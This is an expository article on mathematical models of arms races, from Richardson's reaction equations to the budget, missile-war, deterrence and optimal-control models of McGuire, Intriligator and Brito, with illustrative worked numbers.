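# Arms races as deliberate choice: optimizing and differential-game models of arms accumulation

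## Richardson's equations and what it means to derive them from choice

In an arms race, two hostile powers acquire weapons in competition with each other over a long period. Older mathematical models use a fixed rule that ties the growth of each state's arms to the arms its rival already has, and they do not represent either state as making choices. In newer models, which economists and engineers developed from the 1960s on, each state chooses its arms to get the most of what it wants (usually security and goods to consume), given what it can afford and what it expects its rival to do. Several of these researchers hoped to derive the older rules from such choices, and so learn when the rules would stop holding.

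The older approach goes back to Lewis Fry Richardson (1881–1953), a Quaker physicist who also did major work on the mathematics of weather. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, traces it to the First World War, when Richardson, serving in the Friends Ambulance Unit, began to write the causes of war as systems of equations. He published a first version in 1919, but it reached a wide audience only in 1960, with the posthumous book *Arms and Insecurity*.

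### The equations and their equilibrium

Let x and y stand for the arms stocks of two countries, that is, the quantity of weapons each holds at a given time t. (Spending per year is a different quantity, though Richardson himself moved between the two.) His equations are

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left-hand side of each equation is the rate at which a country's stock of weapons changes. On the right, ky is the reaction term. The first country arms faster the more weapons the second holds, and k measures the strength of this reaction. The term −ax is fatigue. A country's own weapons slow its further arming because a large stock is expensive to maintain and people tire of paying for it. The constant g is grievance, which does not depend on either country's weapons and is positive when the first country is dissatisfied and negative when it is content. In the second country's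 equation, l, b and h correspond to k, a and g. In *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?*, Richardson (1951) traced the coefficients to motives he took to be common to mankind and added another, submissiveness, because states also hold weapons to overawe an enemy.

If both countries scrap all their weapons while g and h are positive, then dx/dt = g and dy/dt = h, so both start to rearm at once. The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* quote Richardson's summary that "mutual disarmament without satisfaction is not permanent".

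An equilibrium is a pair of stocks at which neither changes. Setting both speeds to zero gives two straight lines, x = (ky + g)/a and y = (lx + h)/b, and unless the lines are parallel they cross at one point:

x* = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl), y* = (lg + ah)/(ab − kl)

The equilibrium is stable if both countries return to it after a small disturbance. To test for this, measure each stock by its distance from the crossing point, X = x − x* and Y = y − y*. The grievances then cancel, leaving dX/dt = kY − aX and dY/dt = lX − bY. The solutions of this pair grow or shrink like e^(λt), where λ is a root of

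λ² + (a + b)λ + (ab − kl) = 0

Both roots are real. Their sum is −(a + b), which is negative, and their product is ab − kl. When ab > kl, the product is positive, so both roots are negative and every disturbance dies away. When ab < kl, one root is positive and almost any disturbance grows. Stability therefore requires the product of the two sides' fatigue coefficients to exceed the product of their reaction coefficients. Grievance moves the equilibrium but does not affect whether the stocks return to it.

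If two identical countries have a = b = 1, g = h = 10 and reaction coefficients k = l = 0.5, then ab = 1 exceeds kl = 0.25, so the equilibrium is stable. Both stocks settle at 10/(1 − 0.5) = 20. Starting from no weapons, each country covers half of the remaining distance to 20 about every 1.4 time units.

If reaction rises to 1.2 and the other values stay the same, the formula puts the crossing point at 10/(1 − 1.2) = −50. No country can hold −50 weapons, so the two cannot reach an equilibrium. Any difference between their stocks still dies out quickly, at rate a + k = 2.2, but the distance of their average stock from −50 grows at rate k − a = 0.2, doubling about every 3.5 time units. Two countries that start with nothing hold 50 each after 3.5 units, 150 after 7 and 350 after a little over 10. From then on, their stocks slightly more than double in each interval. In this runaway case, both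 stocks grow without approaching a finite equilibrium. Bellany (1975), in *The Richardson theory of ‘arms races’*, compared such growth to a sum of money at compound interest.

Unstable equations need not produce a race, however. If reaction stays at 1.2 but both countries are content, with g = h = −10, the crossing point moves to +50. If both stocks start above 50, they grow without limit, even though neither side has any grievance; if both start below 50, they fall to zero. Richardson concluded from cases like this that much of what people blame on aggressive intentions (g and h) is really defensiveness (k and l).

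Unlimited growth is impossible in practice. Beckmann, Gattke and colleagues (2017), in *A critique of the Richardson equations*, suggest treating it as movement towards a threshold beyond which the conflict changes in nature, for instance into open war. The two equations do not specify where that threshold lies.

### "If they did not stop to think"

Richardson did not claim that statesmen must behave this way. In *Arms and Insecurity* he called the equations merely "a description of what people would do if they did not stop to think", a remark Smith finds enigmatic. He defended the approach by arguing that large groups behave more regularly than individuals, but he admitted in the 1951 article that treating them as deterministic is a caricature.

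He also thought that the years before 1914 fitted the caricature well. He assumed equal coefficients for the two opposing alliances, which reduces the pair of equations to a single one for their combined arms, with growth rate k − a. He measured arms by defence budgets and subtracted trade between the blocs as a sign of goodwill. He estimated that goodwill would just have offset a combined budget of £194 million. The actual budget was £199 million in 1909, and the excess over £194 million roughly doubled each year, from about £5 million in 1909 to 11, 21, 45 and 95 million in the following four years. Futility Closet's *The Tipping Point* (2016) reproduces the passage in which Richardson concluded that foreign politics then had a "rather machine-like quality". The close fit doesn't establish that the alliances were reacting to each other because, as Smith points out, exponential growth can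 also come from processes inside each country, such as a military-industrial complex, or from two countries responding to a third.

In his lecture *Three Modes of Conflict*, Rapoport (1978), a mathematician who had helped get Richardson's papers published, replied to the remark about not stopping to think by asking what is likely to happen if people do think. He pointed to game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Political scientists have criticized Richardson's model on the same grounds. In *An Optimal Control Model of Arms Races*, Gillespie, Zinnes and colleagues (1977) noted that critics had long faulted Richardson for leaving out the goals of nations. Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, observes that Richardson's states react automatically, without deciding how much to arm or whether to attack.

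The practical complaint is that Richardson named the coefficients and gave motives for them, but no way to calculate them from anything more basic, so nobody can say when they would change. Smith lists three interpretations of a and b that give equations of the same form: fatigue, as Richardson had it; the speed at which a country moves towards the stock of arms it wants; or bureaucratic inertia.

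The choice between them changes the outcome if a doubles for both countries in the runaway example, where a = 1, k = 1.2 and g = 10. If a is fatigue, k and g can stay the same. Fatigue then outweighs reaction, and both stocks settle at 10/(2 − 1.2) = 12.5. If a is instead the speed of adjustment, the first equation is dx/dt = a(1.2y + 10 − x), where 1.2y + 10 is the stock the country wants. Doubling a then doubles k and g too, and the race runs away twice as fast. Even a perfect estimate of a would therefore not show whether a policy that raised it would end the race or speed it up.

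The outcome also depends on what each country reacts to. Richardson tried a version in which each side responds to the gap between the rival's stock and its own, and found that it is stable for all positive coefficients. With a reaction of 1.2 to the gap, the two countries in the example would settle at 10 weapons each. He judged this version inadequate as a description because arms races do occur. Beckmann and colleagues let each side respond to increases in the rival's level, and their version is stable if both answer each increase with a smaller one. Stability can also depend on how quickly countries react. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026) uses a more general form of the equations and finds that the equilibrium loses stability once the delay in decision-making passes a critical length. Richardson's framework offers no reason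 to prefer one of these rules to another, except that one may fit the record more closely.

In Richardson's defence, Smith argues that the vagueness of the equations let scholars apply them to very different rivalries and raised useful questions, much as supply and demand curves do for economists who do not take them literally. Explicit optimization also has drawbacks. Beckmann and colleagues hold that differential games, the continuous-time games to which researchers turned after Richardson, had difficulty handling the non-linear relations common in conflict, and that findings about how people make decisions favour some form of limited rationality. The political scientist Dieter Senghaas, whom Smith cites, held that armaments policy follows its own domestic imperatives, so a critic like him would reject either kind of model if it made the rival the driving force.

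### What a model of choice has to supply

To replace the fixed rule with a decision, a modeller has to specify four things.

1. An objective: the quantity that each state maximizes, or the cost that it minimizes. Without one there is no sense in which a given number of weapons is too many.
2. A constraint, most often a budget, which makes resources spent on arms unavailable for consumption. Fatigue then has a possible source, because the sacrifice grows as the weapons pile up.
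3. Information: whether a state can see the rival's stock, and how soon.
4. A belief about what the rival will do next. The simplest is that its present stock will stay as it is; economists call a response on that basis myopic adjustment.

From these a modeller can try to derive k, a and g. McGuire and Intriligator did so with a budget and a missile war, and Simaan and Cruz with a differential game. If the attempt succeeds, the coefficients become formulas in prices, incomes and aims, so the modeller can predict how a change in any of these would affect the race. The attempt fails if the best rule is nonlinear, has a negative reaction term, or depends on something Richardson left out.

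A model can let just one nation choose its armaments. Gillespie and colleagues gave one nation an objective and found the path of armaments that best meets it against a rival that follows Richardson's equation. When both nations choose, the problem becomes a game.

A reaction function is a rule that gives one side's arms, or its investment in arms, for each level of the other side's arms. Similarly, a café owner has a reaction function if she has decided what to charge for coffee at each price the café opposite might set. Richardson's two straight lines can serve as reaction functions, but they are not derived from a motive. Intriligator (1964), in *Some simple models of arms races*, supplied one by defining each side's curve as its optimal weapons stock for each level of the opponent's stock.

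In a Nash equilibrium each side's choice is the best available to it given the other's, so neither gains by changing alone, though both might gain by changing together. In Rapoport's description, each superpower was better off armed whatever the other did, yet both would have been at least as safe, and richer, had both disarmed. A resting point of Richardson's equations need not be a Nash equilibrium, because the stocks there have stopped changing but may not be either side's best choice given the other's.

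Discounting means giving less weight to a benefit or cost the further in the future it is. Someone who values £95 today the same as £100 in a year has a yearly discount factor of 0.95. At that factor, a benefit ten years away counts for about 60 per cent of its face value, compared with about 11 per cent at a factor of 0.8. Weapons cost money now and may protect a country for decades, so the discount factor affects how many are worth buying.

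The remaining distinction is between open-loop and feedback strategies. A state with an open-loop strategy fixes its whole path of investment at the start. A state with a feedback strategy fixes a rule that sets investment according to the current stocks, as a thermostat turns the heating up when the room is cold. A rival can change the state's investment by building more weapons only if the state follows a feedback rule. A calculating rival will then consider whether that change helps or hurts it when deciding whether to build each weapon.

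Fearon uses Markov perfect equilibrium, a demanding form of feedback equilibrium. Each state's rule must be its best reply to the other's at every pair of arms levels, including pairs they would never reach if both followed their rules. This excludes threats that a state would not want to carry out when the time came. Richardson's equations already have the form of feedback rules, since they make the growth of arms depend on current stocks. A model of choice has to establish whether a state would ever adopt them if it looked ahead and knew that its rival was doing the same.

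## Reaction rules from a budget and from a missile war: McGuire and Intriligator

In the mid-1960s two American economists, Michael Intriligator and Martin McGuire, tried to derive reaction functions from what states want. Intriligator began with a 1964 memorandum on reaction curves for the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the American military. McGuire (1965) followed with *Secrecy and the Arms Race*, a theory of how great powers accumulate strategic weapons. Rattinger (1976), in *Econometrics and Arms Races*, counts both works among the studies that departed from Richardson's "black-box" treatment of the state. These studies grew out of operations research, decision theory and game theory.

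Intriligator gave each side a single decision, the size of its weapons stock, and recast two older models, Richardson's and the ratio-goal model, as pairs of reaction curves. In the ratio-goal model, each side wants a fixed multiple of its rival's stock. If each wants 10 per cent more than the other has, both are satisfied only when neither has any weapons, and from any other starting point the stocks grow without limit. If one side wants 10 per cent more and the other wants only 80 per cent of its rival's stock, each round of replies multiplies the stocks by 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88, so they shrink toward zero.

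Intriligator saw that both models neglected constraints and strategy, where strategy means what the weapons would do in a war. Adding a budget constraint leads to a different reaction function than adding a model of a missile war.

### A reaction function from a budget

The following example is a simplified illustration that neither economist published. A country has a yearly income Y, which it divides between consumption C and arms M. Each weapon costs one unit of income a year to keep, so M is also the number of weapons it holds. Its rival holds R. The country's security is M − cR + s, where c is the number of its own weapons it needs to offset one of the rival's, and s is the security it would have if neither side were armed, thanks perhaps to an ocean between them. The country chooses C and M to maximize

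ln C + w ln(M − cR + s), subject to C + M = Y

The logarithms mean that an extra unit of consumption or security is worth less the more of it the country already has. The weight w measures how much the country cares about security.

One more unit of income adds 1/C to the objective if the country consumes it and w/(M − cR + s) if it buys arms. At the best choice these are equal, so security is w times consumption. Substituting Y − M for C and solving for M gives the reaction function:

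M = (wY + cR − s)/(1 + w)

With Y = 1000, w = 0.25, c = 1 and s = 100, the reaction rule is M = 120 + 0.8R. The country wants 120 weapons against an unarmed rival and eight more for every ten that the rival adds.

Two such countries settle at a Nash equilibrium of 600 weapons each, because 120 + 0.8 × 600 = 600. Each then consumes 400 and has a security of 600 − 600 + 100 = 100. With no weapons, they would have the same security and could each consume 1000. But they would not stay unarmed, because either country would prefer to give up 120 units of consumption to raise its security from 100 to 220.

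Governments rarely rebuild an arsenal at once. Suppose that each country closes the gap between the stock it wants and the stock it has at a rate u:

dM/dt = u[(wY + cR − s)/(1 + w) − M]

This myopic adjustment rule is Richardson's equation, with reaction coefficient k = uc/(1 + w), fatigue coefficient a = u and grievance g = u(wY − s)/(1 + w).

These formulas give the coefficients meanings that Richardson's names do not suggest. The "fatigue" coefficient, a, is here the speed of adjustment, one of the readings that Smith lists. Income affects only g, the "grievance" term, so a richer country holds more weapons at every level of the rival's stock but reacts no more strongly to each weapon the rival adds. An ocean between the countries lowers g without reducing any actual grievance. In the example g is positive, at 120u, although neither country has any complaint against the other.

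Changing the weight on security shows what the derivation adds. If w rises from 0.25 to 0.5 in both countries, the reaction function becomes M = 267 + 0.67R. Both sides now settle at 800 weapons and consume only 200 each, still with a security of 100. But the curve is flatter, so an analyst who measured only the reaction to each rival weapon would wrongly conclude that the race had become milder.

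The curve flattens because of how a country divides a loss between consumption and security. Each new rival weapon harms it as much as losing one unit of income would. At w = 0.25 it cuts consumption by 0.8 of a unit to buy arms and lets its security fall by the other 0.2. At w = 0.5 it cuts consumption by only 0.67 of a unit, because at every level of R it already spends more on arms and has less consumption left to give up. Richardson's k and g are therefore not independent. A modeller who raises g to represent a more anxious country without changing k will overstate the equilibrium.

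The two curves meet at a positive level of arms only if c/(1 + w) is below 1. If it takes 1.5 weapons to offset each rival weapon, and w is 0.25, the rule becomes M = 120 + 1.2R and the stocks climb until they reach the budget limit. Under this rule, the country spends its whole income on arms when the rival holds about 733 weapons.

Real economic limits probably take effect earlier and more gradually. Rattinger reports that reviewers regarded a 1967 model by Caspary as the most elaborate account of how economic burdens slow a race. Later econometric studies used cruder cost constraints, largely because Caspary's model was nonlinear and hard to estimate. In *Economic Models of Arms Races*, Brubaker (1973) argued that the whole approach still had major problems, but that economic concepts could at least help to state the issue.

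### Dividing a fixed budget

A budget also forces a government to choose between kinds of weapons. In *The Structure of Choice Between Deterrence and Defense*, McGuire (1967) took each superpower's total spending as given and asked how it would divide the money between forces that inflict damage and forces that limit it, such as missile defence. The two sides' choices together determine how much damage each would suffer in a war. McGuire drew reaction functions for both sides, assuming that each prefers offensive forces whatever the other does. Both then face damage of 50 to 75 per cent or more, although both would prefer an outcome in which each threatened and suffered less. McGuire thought both could benefit from trading lives one for one, reducing potential deaths from perhaps 150 million to between 10 and 50 million, which he considered enough for deterrence.

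He saw two ways to get there. The superpowers could agree to cut their budgets, or defensive technology could become cheap enough for each side to choose more defence out of self-interest. The second would need no treaty on offensive missiles, but it would work only if budgets stayed under control. If both sides also spent much more, and larger forces favoured the attacker, they could lose part or all of the gain.

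In comments printed with the paper, Harold Demsetz complained that McGuire had simply asserted that technology was moving in favour of defence, while Jerome Rothenberg, at the same conference, had assumed the reverse. Neither had given evidence, though their policy conclusions depended on which way technology was moving. Intriligator, commenting on Rothenberg, doubted that the categories of offence and defence were usable. He wrote that a missile defence protects lives if it stops a missile aimed at a city, but if it stops one aimed at a missile silo, it protects a weapon that its owner may then fire. McGuire had conceded much of this, since he held that whether a weapon inflicts or limits damage depends on the circumstances in which a war breaks out.

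Robert Eisner objected to the objective function itself. He argued that economists know a company's managers may want different things from its owners, yet the strategists gave each country a single set of preferences. He cited a report that President Kennedy had put the odds of the Soviet Union going to war over the Cuban missiles at between one in three and even, and asked whether removing the missiles had been worth that risk to the American people. In the budget example, the equivalent question is whose weight on security w represents. If it is the leaders', the equilibrium of 600 may be a best reply for each government and still be far from what its citizens would choose.

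### What secrecy does to the best reply

In the budget example, each country knew exactly how many weapons its rival had. McGuire's 1965 book deals with countries that lack this exact knowledge. He built on the economic theory of duopoly, a market with two sellers who must each consider the other when making decisions. His two world powers are in a similar position because he assumes each sees the other as its main, if not its only, threat.

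In his 1967 paper, McGuire explains why ignorance can push both sides towards more offensive spending. A government may not know how accurate or reliable the weapons are, how a war would unfold, how the rival would respond to a change in forces, or how well the rival anticipates the government's own responses. Military tradition encourages planners to be pessimistic, so they tend to underestimate the damage their own forces could do and overestimate what the enemy's could do. McGuire thought that Soviet planners probably did the same.

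Extending the budget example shows how much this matters for the size of the stocks. Suppose each country knows only that its rival has either 50 weapons more or 50 fewer than its best estimate, with equal chances, and that the estimate is correct. An extra unit of security is worth more when security is scarce, so the danger of having too little outweighs the chance of having more than enough. Both countries now settle at 700 weapons. At that level each expects a security of either 50 or 150, so one more weapon is worth on average 0.25 × ½ × (1/50 + 1/150) = 1/300, which is also what a unit of consumption is worth to a country with 300 left to consume.

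If planners act on the worst case instead, they add 50 to their estimate and the rule becomes M = 120 + 0.8(R + 50), or 160 + 0.8R. Both sides then settle at 800. Allowing for an error of 50 adds 200 weapons to each arsenal, because each country also arms against the other's precautions, but leaves their actual security at 100.

Both countries would therefore gain if both gave up secrecy. But McGuire pointed out that in this kind of duopoly a government benefits from concealing how it has divided its forces, or from deceiving the rival about how well they work, while keeping track of the rival's choices. He saw little hope of reducing the uncertainty without major exchanges of information. He also doubted that analysts could infer Soviet preferences from past Soviet choices, since they did not know what the weapons had cost or how large the budget had been. Anyone estimating an optimizing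 model from military spending faces the same problem.

The effect of secrecy depends on whether planners overestimate or underestimate their rival. If both countries guess 50 too low, the same calculation gives 400 weapons each. Wohlstetter (1974), in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, tested the common belief that American officials always overestimated the Soviet Union, using 51 newly declassified predictions of how many missiles and bombers it would deploy. Wohlstetter found that after the brief "missile gap" period, officials were underestimating the future size of Soviet offensive forces, even as the theory that they regularly overestimated it became more popular. The predictions covered deployments that had not yet visibly started, so they are better evidence of what officials expected the Soviet Union to do next than of what they knew about its current stock. Even so, they make it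 unsafe to assume that secrecy always adds to an arms race.

O'Neill (1990), in *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War*, describes a later model by Sobel in which two aggressive governments each know their own strength and can choose to prove it. If only governments above some level of strength reveal it, one just below that level will want to reveal too, so that its rival doesn't take it for a typical member of the weaker, silent group. The same reasoning applies to the next strongest, and so on, so secrecy breaks down, starting with the strongest governments. Both sides may be worse off, because once they know who is stronger, the stronger one attacks. O'Neill also discusses a model by Nalebuff in which secrecy does harm. Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw later asked how observing the rival changes the result when weapons stocks build up over time.

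### Intriligator's missile war

The budget example takes c, the number of weapons needed to offset one of the rival's, as given. Intriligator's work on missile wars, which he began publishing in 1967, shows where such a number could come from. Brito and Intriligator (1974), in *Uncertainty and the Stability of the Armaments Race*, summarize the basic version. Two countries have one kind of weapon, a missile, and can fire it either at the enemy's missiles (a counterforce strike) or at the enemy's cities (a countervalue strike). Let M₁ and M₂ be the missiles that each has left at a given moment of the war, and N₁ the casualties so far in country 1. Then

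dM₁/dt = −α₁M₁ − fβ₂α₂M₂

dN₁/dt = v(1 − β₂)α₂M₂

Country 1 loses missiles when it fires them, at a rate α₁ that it can set between zero and a fixed maximum, and when the enemy destroys them on the ground. Country 2 fires α₂M₂ missiles per unit of time and aims a share β₂ of them at country 1's missiles. Each of these destroys f missiles. The rest are aimed at country 1's cities, where each causes v casualties. Country 2 has a matching pair of equations.

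Each country chooses its rate of fire and its targets at every moment, and cares about the missiles and casualties on both sides when the war ends. This makes the war a differential game. Intriligator found that the best strategies use only extreme choices. A country first aims all its fire at enemy missiles and later switches entirely to cities, and it fires at the maximum rate and then stops. Counterforce fire, which targets missiles, is worth more early in the war because it destroys missiles that the enemy has not yet used.

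In the 1974 paper, Brito and Intriligator added two complications. A missile takes time to arrive, so a country that detects a launch can fire its own before the incoming ones land. An attacker also cannot tell which silos are already empty, so the longer the enemy has been firing, the more likely a missile aimed at a silo is to hit an empty one. In their war plan for a country that strikes first and targets both missiles and cities, the attacker still switches only once, from missiles to cities. If the enemy stops firing before the switch, the attacker keeps shooting at silos until it has targeted all of them. When planning, the attacker assumes that the enemy will do whatever hurts the attacker most. Brito and Intriligator defended this as a worst-case analysis, suitable for contingency plans.

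### The stock that survives a first strike

Intriligator used deterrence to connect the missile war to Richardson's model in *Strategic Considerations in the Richardson Model of Arms Races*, a 1971 conference paper that he published in 1975. A country deters an attack if enough of its missiles would survive a first strike to inflict damage the attacker would find unacceptable. The missile-war equations determine how many missiles the country needs before the strike.

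Suppose country 2 strikes first. It fires at rate α for a time θ, aiming every missile at country 1's missiles (β₂ = 1), and country 1 does not fire until the strike is over. Country 2's stock shrinks exponentially, so by the end of the strike it has fired a share φ = 1 − e^(−αθ) of its missiles. If it fires one tenth of its remaining stock per minute (α = 0.1), it has fired 80 per cent after about 16 minutes. Each missile fired destroys f of country 1's, so country 1 has M₁ − fφM₂ left.

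Let n be the number of surviving missiles that would do unacceptable damage, which is the casualty level that would deter the attacker divided by the casualties that each surviving missile would cause. Country 1 deters an attack if it has at least

M₁ = n + fφM₂

This requirement is linear in the rival's stock. If each country moves gradually towards its requirement at rate u, the result is again Richardson's equation, with k = ufφ, a = u and g = un. The reaction coefficient k now depends on how many missiles a first strike would destroy, and the grievance term g depends on the size of the retaliatory force, with neither reflecting hatred or fear.

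Suppose a country needs 120 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and an attacker would fire 80 per cent of its stock. If each missile fired destroys 0.5 enemy missiles on average, the slope of the country's reaction line is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and it needs 120 + 0.4M₂ missiles, where M₂ is its rival's stock. Two such countries settle at 200 missiles each. An attacker would then fire 160 and destroy 80, leaving its rival with exactly 120.

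If each missile destroys 1.5 enemy missiles, the slope is 1.2 and no finite equilibrium exists. Equal stocks are never safe, because either country could fire 80 per cent of its missiles and destroy 120 per cent of the number the other holds. Each country is only trying to have 120 missiles left after an attack. But if both start with 120 and keep responding to each other, they will want 264, then 437, then 644, even if neither wants superiority for its own sake.

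As with Richardson's coefficients, stability depends on the product of the two slopes. If country 2's missiles destroy 1.5 enemy missiles each and country 1's only 0.5, the product is 1.2 × 0.4 = 0.48 and the race does reach an equilibrium, with about 508 missiles in country 1 and 323 in country 2. The country that faces the better missiles has to hold more missiles itself. Country 1 would appear to be seeking superiority, though both countries are applying the same standard of safety.

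A missile could destroy more than one enemy missile if it carried several accurate warheads and each enemy silo held one missile. McGuire considered the same technology in 1967 but asked who would want to strike first. With single-warhead missiles in hardened and scattered silos, an attacker uses more than one missile for each one it destroys, so each side would rather the other struck first. If each missile can destroy two or more, the side that fires first has the advantage, and McGuire saw a potential for "disastrous instability". An attacker destroys more missiles than it uses once f exceeds 1, but if attackers fire 80 per cent of their stock, the arms requirement grows without limit only once f exceeds 1.25. Between these values, two countries could have a stable equilibrium in missile numbers and still be tempted to strike first in a crisis.

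The formula also implies that a country can escape the arms race without an agreement. A country with 120 missiles on submarines that the enemy cannot find meets the requirement whatever the enemy builds, so the slope of its reaction function is zero. In McGuire's diagrams, when forces include such submarines, attack appeals only to a government resigned to very high damage on both sides.

The straight line leaves out cost. Brito and Intriligator added it by dividing each state's decisions between two authorities. Military authorities work out the best war plan for every pair of initial stocks. The value of this plan is a defence index, which measures security and rises with the country's own stock and falls with its rival's. Political authorities then decide how much to spend, as in Brito's model of arms and consumption over time. Brito and Intriligator proved that an equilibrium exists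 if the defence index behaves suitably at high stocks, and that it is stable if both countries adjust myopically. Part of the proof depends on the budget. No country will give up all consumption, so the stock it can maintain is limited, and it cannot follow the slope of 1.2 indefinitely.

They also recognised that the goals given to the military might depend on the weapons it already had. The American Air Force had favoured strikes on missiles and the Navy strikes on cities, perhaps, they suggested, because bombers and land-based missiles were suited to hitting missiles and submarine missiles to hitting cities. If a service chooses its strategy to fit its existing weapons, the stock partly determines the objective as well as being derived from it.

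### Can building more missiles prevent a war?

If safety depends on how many missiles would survive an attack, two countries can have too few missiles to be safe. Intriligator and Brito (1984), in *Can Arms Races Lead to the Outbreak of War?*, argued that both arms races and disarming races can lead to either war or peace, depending on how many missiles each side has at the start and at the end.

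In the example with f = 0.5, two countries with 100 missiles each do not deter each other. An attacker would fire 80 and destroy 40, leaving the victim with 60 of the 120 it needs to deter. If both build up to 300, an attack would leave the victim with 180, so each side deters the other. Cutting both arsenals from 300 to 100 would end this mutual deterrence. Intriligator had made a similar point in his 1967 comments, where he rejected general disarmament because in a disarmed world "a few weapons can be decisive".

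In a race in quality, by contrast, both countries might keep 300 missiles but improve them until each destroys 1.5 others. A first strike could then wipe out the victim's whole force. Intriligator and Brito found that a qualitative race can thus promote crisis instability, meaning the temptation to strike first when war seems near. Larger numbers offer some protection, since mutual deterrence lasts until f reaches 0.75 with 300 missiles each and until it reaches 1 with 600 each. Intriligator and Brito therefore concluded that the American and Soviet build-up of the 1960s and 1970s had reduced the chance of war and insured both sides against better missiles. In the example, however, no number of missiles is enough to maintain mutual deterrence once f passes 1.25.

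Mayer (1986), in *Arms Races and War Initiation*, objected that these conclusions depended on questionable assumptions about when a government would launch a nuclear attack and about the nature of nuclear war. He built two sets of alternative models. In most cases, an arms race was unlikely to produce a stable peace, and in at least one model mutual deterrence might not be possible. His main conclusion was that mutual disarmament to moderate levels would not make war more likely and might make it less likely.

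The two sides disagree less about disarmament than they first appear to. In the example, a cut from 1000 missiles each to 300 leaves deterrence intact, so Intriligator and Brito's reasoning gives no ground for opposing it. Mayer accepted that near-complete disarmament is hazardous if security means the ability to inflict painful retribution, but he questioned that definition. Two neighbours with no missiles cannot deter each other by this standard, but neither has the means to attack, and they may have no reason to. The missile-war equations leave out why a government would want a war, so they cannot show how dangerous near-complete disarmament would be.

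The claim about the Cold War is weaker than the logical point, which needs only one set of plausible numbers for which more missiles mean more safety. To show that the actual build-up made war less likely, Intriligator and Brito would also need to know how many missiles each side would have lost in a first strike, how much damage each government considered unacceptable, and whether the larger arsenals brought dangers of their own. They had already explored that last possibility in a model published in 1977. As O'Neill describes it, nations buy weapons to claim a larger share of the world's goods, and the arsenals increase the risk of war.

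A more recent model also counts what states spend on deterrence. In *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024) let two states choose their arms and then decide whether to attack. They found that states fare best when defence has a large advantage, because a small force then deters attack, and worst when the attacker's advantage is intermediate. The missile example has a similar pattern over part of its range. The stock each side needs rises from 200 missiles at a slope of 0.4 to 600 at 0.8 and 1200 at 0.9, so peace becomes more expensive as the slope approaches 1. When the offensive advantage is very high, Bressler and colleagues expect war to be likely but smaller, quicker and less destructive, and they rank this above the intermediate case. That ranking is hard to apply to nuclear missiles, because a victim with only a few surviving missiles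 could still destroy several cities.

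## Brito's model of arms and consumption over time

A government pays for a missile once and then has it for years. The budget example leaves this out, because in it a country pays a yearly charge per weapon and its choice today has no effect on later years. In *A Dynamic Model of an Armaments Race* (1972), the economist Dagobert Brito modelled a country that gives up consumption now to build a lasting stock of weapons for security later. When Brito and Intriligator restated the model in 1974, they took its defence index, D, from their missile-war equations.

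### The problem each country solves

A country produces Y a year and divides it between consumption C and new weapons Z. It holds M weapons and its rival holds R. Each year it loses a fraction b of its stock to wear, or spends the equivalent on upkeep. It chooses C and Z at every moment from now on to maximize

∫₀^∞ e^(−rt) U[C, D(M, R)] dt, subject to dM/dt = Z − bM and Y = C + Z

Utility, U, rises with consumption and with security, and each extra unit of either adds less than the one before. The factor e^(−rt) discounts future utility, and a more patient country has a lower r.

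A government that cared only about the present moment would buy no weapons, since a purchase cuts consumption at once and improves security only afterwards. Optimal control, the standard technique for such problems, deals with this by attaching a price to the stock. Everything that matters at one moment then fits into a single expression, the Hamiltonian:

H = U[C, D(M, R)] + q(Z − bM) + λ(Y − C − Z)

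The first term is current utility. The second is the change in the stock multiplied by its shadow price q, which is the utility, now and later, of one more weapon. The third imposes the budget constraint, with λ as the value of one more unit of output. Four conditions describe the best plan.

1. The country consumes until one more unit of consumption is worth exactly λ. Brito and Intriligator assume that the first scrap of consumption is infinitely valuable, so no country gives it up entirely.
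2. While the country is buying weapons, q equals λ, because a unit of output must be worth the same in either use. If q is lower than λ, the country buys none and lets the stock wear out. It cannot turn weapons back into consumer goods, so with b = 0.10 it needs about seven years to halve its arsenal even if it stops buying altogether.
3. The shadow price changes over time according to dq/dt = (r + b)q − (∂U/∂D)(∂D/∂M).
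4. The discounted value of the stock, e^(−rt)qM, goes to zero in the distant future. This excludes plans that pile up weapons for a benefit that never arrives.

The third condition is like the one a landlord faces, where the rent and any rise in the house's price must together cover the interest on the money invested and the wear on the building. A weapon's "rent" is the security it adds each year, (∂U/∂D)(∂D/∂M). If that rent stays constant, the shadow price is the rent divided by r + b. With r = 0.05 and b = 0.10, a weapon is worth about 6.7 years (1/0.15) of the security it provides when new.

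### Where the stocks come to rest

In a steady state neither the stock nor its shadow price changes. Setting dq/dt and dM/dt to zero, and using the fact that q equals the marginal utility of consumption, gives

(∂U/∂D)(∂D/∂M) = (r + b) ∂U/∂C, with C = Y − bM

The left side is what one more weapon adds to security each year. The right side is the consumption given up to own it for a year. A £10,000 car that loses 10 per cent of its value a year costs its owner £1,500 a year if the money could have earned 5 per cent elsewhere, and r + b is the same calculation for a weapon that takes one unit of output to make.

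The following numbers are an illustration and do not come from Brito. Let each country's utility be ln C + 0.02 ln(M − R + 100), with Y = 1000, r = 0.05 and b = 0.10. One more weapon adds 0.02/(M − R + 100) a year to utility. Two identical countries hold equal stocks, so M − R cancels and the figure is 0.02/100 = 0.0002. One more unit of consumption adds 1/C. The steady-state condition is therefore

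0.0002 = 0.15/C

This gives C = 750. Each country uses the remaining 250 units, a quarter of its output, to replace the 10 per cent of its weapons that wear out each year, which keeps its stock at 2500. Both countries have a security of 100, the same as if neither had any weapons.

Patience makes this worse. The table gives the result for other discount rates.

| Discount rate r | Worth of a weapon, in years of service | Consumption | Weapons held by each |
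|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 10 | 500 | 5000 |
| 0.02 | 8.3 | 600 | 4000 |
| 0.05 | 6.7 | 750 | 2500 |
| 0.08 | 5.6 | 900 | 1000 |
| 0.10 | 5 | 1000 | 0 |

A patient government puts more value on the later years of a weapon's life, so it is willing to give up more consumption to buy one. At a discount rate of 10 per cent or higher, neither country thinks the first weapon is worth its price, and both stay disarmed. Each country takes its rival's stock as given, so even a farsighted government sees no way to get its rival to hold back by holding back itself.

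Both countries accumulate more weapons even if only one becomes more patient. If the first country lowers r to 0.02 and the second stays at 0.05, they settle at about 3338 and 3327 weapons. The first country gains 11 units of security and the second loses 11. Each now consumes about 667.

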